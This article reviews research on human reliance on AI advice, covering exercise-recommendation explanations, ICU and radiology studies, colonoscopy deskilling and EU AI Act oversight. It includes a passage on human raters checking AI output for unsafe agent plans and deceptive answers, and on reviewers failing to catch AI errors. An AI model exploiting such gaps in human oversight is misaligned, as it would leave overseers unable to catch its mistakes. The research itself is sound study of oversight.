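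Natalie, one of the fictitious patients, is 62 and retired. She does little exercise, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. The unilateral explanation lists the advantages of pilates: the intensity suits her fitness, it builds muscle and flexibility, and she can do it indoors in a group. These points are all true, but they don't explain to a participant who was going to choose resistance training why that would be worse. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility, and Natalie wants both.

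The system that writes these explanations has four modules. The first is the AI that chooses an exercise (the "fact"). The second predicts what a person would choose instead (the "foil"). The third finds the differences between the two choices, and the fourth, a language model (GPT-4), puts those differences into words.

To predict the foil, the researchers scored how well each exercise suits each patient:

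$$f(x,y) = w^{\top}g(x,y).$$

Here $x$ describes the patient, $y$ describes the exercise, $g$ measures how well they match on intensity, goals and preferences, and $w$ gives the weight of each. The researchers fitted one set of weights, $w_e$, to the kinesiology expert's choices and another, $w_h$, to the choices of unaided laypeople. The foil is the incorrect exercise that scores highest under $w_h$.

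The third module then compares the fact and the foil using the expert's weights:

$$\Delta = w_e \circ g(x,y_{\text{fact}}) - w_e \circ g(x,y_{\text{foil}}),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying item by item. A positive number in $\Delta$ marks a respect in which the AI's choice is better, and a negative number marks one in which the foil is better. For Natalie, flexibility is positive and muscle building is negative. The language model receives only the patient's description, the two exercises and these differences, which leaves it little room to make things up. Buçinca checked the explanations for every patient in the experiment and found that the model sometimes confused indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors.

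### What participants learned

The researchers compared five conditions. In one, people had no AI, and in another they saw unilateral explanations. The other three used contrastive explanations and differed in where the foil came from: the system's prediction, a random choice, or the participant's own answer, which they gave before seeing the explanation. Using the participant's own answer makes that condition a version of AI-after. Each of the 628 participants included in the analysis answered five questions unaided, 14 in their assigned condition, and five more unaided. Participants chose from seven exercises, and the AI was right 71% of the time.

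| Condition | Unaided score afterwards | Accuracy with help | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | about 0.3 | – |
| Unilateral | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | – | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, after answering | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

People who saw explanations with predicted foils scored significantly higher on the five-question final test than people who saw unilateral ones (d = 0.35, p = .02 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference was about 0.4 of a question per person, which is modest, but they had seen only 14 explanations. The gain over no AI was larger (d = 0.65), though this comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers excluded participants with near-random accuracy only from the conditions with AI.

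While they had the AI's help, people were about as accurate with predicted foils as with unilateral explanations, although the confidence interval is consistent with a modest loss (d = −0.15, from −0.39 to 0.10). In both conditions, people were well below the AI's 71% accuracy, so neither came close to complementarity.

The benefit of predicting the foil is less certain, since the advantage over random foils was only marginally significant (d = 0.26, p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues note that a random exercise still tends to suit the patient in some way, so it makes a reasonable comparison. In medicine, where a random treatment might be absurd, a good prediction could matter more. They also used one model for everyone, although the laypeople whose answers trained it varied widely in their choices. A personal model might anticipate misconceptions better, but it would first have to learn each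 user's habits.

Asking people for their answer first, so that the system could use it as the foil, made no significant difference to learning or accuracy compared with predicting the foil. People also liked it less. They felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI, perhaps because they repeatedly read explanations of why they were wrong. People who had already chosen the AI's answer got a unilateral explanation, so this condition was not contrastive on every question.

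Contrastive explanations also didn't reduce overreliance. This may be partly because the researchers made the AI's wrong recommendations the mistakes that laypeople were most likely to make. The foil was then the next most likely mistake, so participants read reasons to prefer one wrong answer over another. Some people would have made the same mistakes unaided, so chance agreement with the AI was more likely than in the alien puzzles. But the bad advice clearly did harm as well. On questions where the AI was or would have been wrong, people with help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

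### What explanations do for the people who read them

In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) found that interpretable models could lead people to rely on them more than was reasonable given the information available. They were testing an argument researchers often make for interpretable AI, that people who can see a model's reasoning will know when to reject its advice. They compared decisions made with an interpretable model and with a black-box model, whose reasoning users cannot see, and took account of what people already believed. The amount of overreliance varied between models that seemed equally interpretable.

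The exercise experiments support the same conclusion. People accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations, whether they saw unilateral or contrastive explanations. Skirzynski and colleagues conclude that transparency is currently counterproductive for appropriate reliance, while Buçinca and colleagues found that a better explanation can still improve a person's skill. These findings can both be true because an explanation may teach someone about the task without helping them spot the AI's mistakes.

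The contrastive explanations were not interpretability in the sense Skirzynski and colleagues tested, either. The AI was simulated, and when the researchers made it choose wrongly, the explanation still used the expert's weights to support that choice. The explanation could therefore contain a lot of good information about pilates without showing why the AI had picked it. This may not matter much for teaching, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to accept the recommendation.

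Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving contrastive explanations selectively, when the AI is confident and the user is likely to benefit. In their experiment, among people shown predicted foils, those who scored high on actively open-minded thinking did better afterwards than those who scored low (0.52 against 0.42). Need for Cognition made no significant difference. A support policy could include contrastive explanations as another kind of help, though neither project tested that combination.

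All of the learning results come from questions that people answered in the same session as the help, with no follow-up days or months later. The participants were laypeople who started at about 30% accuracy on the seven-exercise task, so they had many basic facts to learn. Experienced professionals have fewer to learn and are more likely to be trying to keep a skill than to acquire one, but neither project measured how well people keep skills they already have.

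## What the work implies for clinics, language models and human oversight

Swaroop's group studied time pressure with emergency-room doctors in mind, but its participants were online workers solving puzzles about treating imaginary aliens. Those puzzles have known correct answers, which medical decisions often lack.

Intensive-care doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is dangerously low, but they sometimes disagree about who needs them. In *Where do doctors disagree?* (2024), Brown, Raval and colleagues, including Swaroop and Doshi-Velez, looked for these disagreements in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. They trained classifiers that turn each patient's data into a list of numbers, so that similar patients end up close together. They then clustered the points of disagreement into what they call decision regions. The regions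 changed little when the researchers varied the design, and clinical experts checked the descriptions of them.

Disagreement among doctors helps show where decision support could matter. If doctors all treat similar patients the same way, advice will seldom change the treatment, and the records don't show how an alternative would have turned out. Where similar patients got different treatments, a program can at least compare the results. The comparison can still mislead, because a doctor may have chosen a treatment after noticing something that isn't in the records.

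Decision regions come from *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022), earlier work by Celi, Doshi-Velez and other colleagues. Clinicians most often chose vasopressors, with or without fluids, in 10 of the paper's 19 regions, while the learned policies recommended them in 7 or 8. The researchers offered the policies for clinicians to inspect, without claiming they were correct, and found that some recommendations made clinical sense and some didn't.

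All this makes reliance hard to measure. Calculating an overreliance rate requires knowing which advice is non-optimal, and experts disagree about that in a decision region. The decisions where support could matter most are therefore among the hardest to score.

Swaroop also co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024), about tasks like physiotherapy that take a lot of effort before they bring results. The AI is meant to help people keep going, for example when they give too little weight to future benefits. Coming to depend on the AI's prompting is a bigger risk here than copying a wrong answer.

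### Doctors who get wrong advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested AI vasopressor advice on 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. Doctors with identical information prescribed very different doses, so the researchers had no single right answer to score against. They therefore made the unsafe doses extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

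The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The figure rises to 92% if asking for a senior opinion counts as catching the error. This looks much better than the results with aliens, but the errors were easy to spot and the doctors were not in a hurry. They also chose their own doses first, as in AI-after, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients.

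They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. On a real ward, unsafe advice would presumably be rarer than one case in three. If it were one in twenty and the doctors behaved the same way, about 87% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe, and a hospital probably wouldn't tolerate that for long.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in practice.

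Training may not be enough to prevent overreliance on AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. These physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

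### Whether doctors lose skills

The exercise experiments by Buçinca and colleagues measured whether beginners learned. The best evidence on whether experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible polyps on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced the software. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) 28.4% of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

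The study compared 795 earlier colonoscopies with 648 later ones. It did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the two groups differed somewhat. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used detection software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

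| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a moderate loss but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though that study counted adenomas.

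The two studies may not conflict. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish centres also still had the software at the time of the later colonoscopies, whereas it was no longer available in Norway. A doctor who uses AI only on some days may lose vigilance in a way that one who has stopped using it does not, but neither study tested this.

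### Reliance in a conversation

A mammogram rating can be right or wrong, but Ibrahim and 14 colleagues, including Swaroop, argue that the usual measures of reliance break down for language models. Researchers commonly count how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer. For numerical estimates, they can measure how far people move towards the AI's figure. All these methods need a clear moment when advice arrives and a distinct piece of advice to accept or reject.

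A conversation with a language model may not contain a single recommendation that a person either accepts or rejects. Someone drafting a grant application with a chatbot might reject every sentence it writes and still adopt its framing of the project. A long answer can be right in some parts and wrong in others, and people may use some of each. People also ask the same model for career and relationship advice, where there may be no correct answer.

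For these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome:

- **Appropriate reliance:** the person relies on the model and achieves the desired outcome.
- **Overreliance:** the person relies on the model and does not achieve it.
- **Underreliance:** the person does not rely on the model and does not achieve the outcome, when only relying on it would have done so.

These definitions judge reliance by its outcome, which partly depends on luck. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot to help choose between two operations, one with a 95% success rate and one with 80%, and it correctly recommends the first. If 100 patients follow this advice, about five will have a failed operation and count as having overrelied, although none of them did anything wrong. Someone who puts all their savings into one company's shares on a chatbot's advice and doubles their money would count as having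 relied appropriately.

This also conflicts with the paper's opening definition of overreliance, which is relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities. Averaging over many people would help, since the 95% operation would still have better results overall. For a single decision, though, someone has to judge whether the advice was sound given what was known at the time, and the paper uses outcomes because open-ended advice is hard to judge. The definitions seem better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot than to deciding whether a particular person relied on one too much.

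The paper's remedies apply to the model, the interface and the user. Developers could stop rewarding unwarranted confidence and train models to express uncertainty. Interfaces could show the model's limits, require an extra click before important decisions, or drop human-like features such as typing indicators. Users could learn how models fail from plain summaries instead of benchmark scores.

Extra steps, expressions of uncertainty and training each have a weakness that the reliance experiments help to show. Extra steps take time, as AI-after did under time pressure. Expressions of uncertainty only help if the model is less certain when it is wrong, an assumption built into Swaroop's personalised policy. Training may not be enough, since the physicians who followed the errors planted in ChatGPT's advice had already taken a course.

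### When the AI is better than the doctor

Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that overreliance will remain a concern as AI improves. They say that a more capable system's errors are harder to detect because its output is more convincing, and that people should still oversee such systems for legal and social reasons. They are responding to the objection that overreliance will matter less because people who follow a system that is nearly always right will seldom go wrong.

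Medical AI has improved enough to test this argument. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's account of an earlier test, says the system imitates a panel of doctors who approach a case differently. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials.

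These figures are for the AI and the physicians working separately, so they don't show how doctors would use the AI's advice. They do allow a rough estimate of how much a doctor could improve on the AI's answers. If the doctor's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the doctor would be right on 36% of the cases the AI gets wrong, or about 6% of all cases. Even a doctor who always chose correctly between the two answers would only raise accuracy from 83% to about 89%. The possible gain is likely to be smaller, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for doctors too.

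Rejecting correct advice does a lot of harm at these levels of accuracy. If doctors replaced each diagnosis they rejected with their own, and were still right 36% of the time, they would have to be almost nine times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one just to match the accuracy of accepting every diagnosis. In Festor and colleagues' study, which used a different task, doctors were about three times as likely to stop unsafe advice as safe advice.

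The objection is largely right about average accuracy. For a doctor with this system and these cases, underreliance would probably do more harm than overreliance. Medical Economics reports a similar argument about physicians who override more accurate AI, and cites a 2025 review of 52 studies in which physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI's advantage also extends beyond simulations. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency-department cases.

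The reply is still right about detection. At 83% accuracy, the AI is wrong on about one very hard case in six. Physicians got most of the very hard cases wrong, so asking a doctor to diagnose the patient again is a poor way to find the AI's errors. Ordering another test or asking a specialist might work better, because neither depends on the doctor already knowing the answer.

### Human oversight

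A human reviewer protects people from an AI's errors only if the reviewer can detect them and has the time and authority to act. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, addresses part of this problem. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers under the Act should be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or reverse them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong.

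Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this. They focus mainly on AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf and ask for approval along the way. The agent may produce plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. The researchers also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. The Polish colonoscopy results fit that claim better than the Norwegian ones.

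*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on people who check AI output. It reports 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on tasks such as recognising unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Some raters worked unaided. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, or worked through the task in parts, most of which Google's Gemini had already filled in. The table gives the accuracy of three-person groups.

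| Help | All questions: unaided | All questions: with help | AI wrong: unaided | AI wrong: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task in parts (Gemini) | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Swaroop's group found a similar pattern under time pressure, when AI-before raised overreliance a lot and lowered accuracy only slightly. The difference between overall accuracy and error correction matters more in oversight, because reviewers help only by catching errors. On one set of detailed, unsafe agent plans, unaided groups missed about 10%, compared with 19% for groups with candidate answers and 15% for those who worked in parts.

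Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. Still, their results are a reason to record a reviewer's judgement before showing them the AI's. The hard part is then combining the two judgements. A perfect rule for choosing between unaided people and Sonnet would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. Across 260 set-ups, the rules the researchers tried did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources. Sonnet's stated confidence was only a limited guide. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

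Ibrahim and colleagues, including Swaroop, argue that people should continue to oversee capable AI and that regulators need precise measures of overreliance to make rules work. They do not specify how accurate a reviewer must be. But the experiments seem to imply that a law should require evidence that reviewers catch errors, since having a person review the AI's output does not guarantee that they will.

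Reliance drills are one way to get that evidence. An organisation plants mistakes in AI advice and records whether staff notice, much as Swaroop's group did with probe questions. A hospital would have to intercept every planted error before it reached a patient, or run the drill in a simulator. Festor and colleagues needed about an hour with each doctor to test two unsafe recommendations.

A handful of errors is also too few to judge how well an individual catches them. Someone who catches only 55% of errors will still catch five in a row about 5% of the time. Frequent drills would give better estimates, but they could make staff unusually watchful or teach them to reject good advice. A drill should therefore also count how often people reject correct recommendations.

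Liability for errors that a reviewer misses is a separate question. In December 2024, Swaroop and co-authors presented two workshop papers on liability for AI agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* draws lessons from the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, and *AI Agents & Liability* connects research on machine learning and human-computer interaction to policy. The Act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while an authorised car is driving itself. Doctors have no comparable protection, and Sánchez notes that they might be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. England's National Health Service has already received its first negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor. If courts ask whether a competent doctor would have caught the AI's mistake, experiments on reliance could help answer that question.
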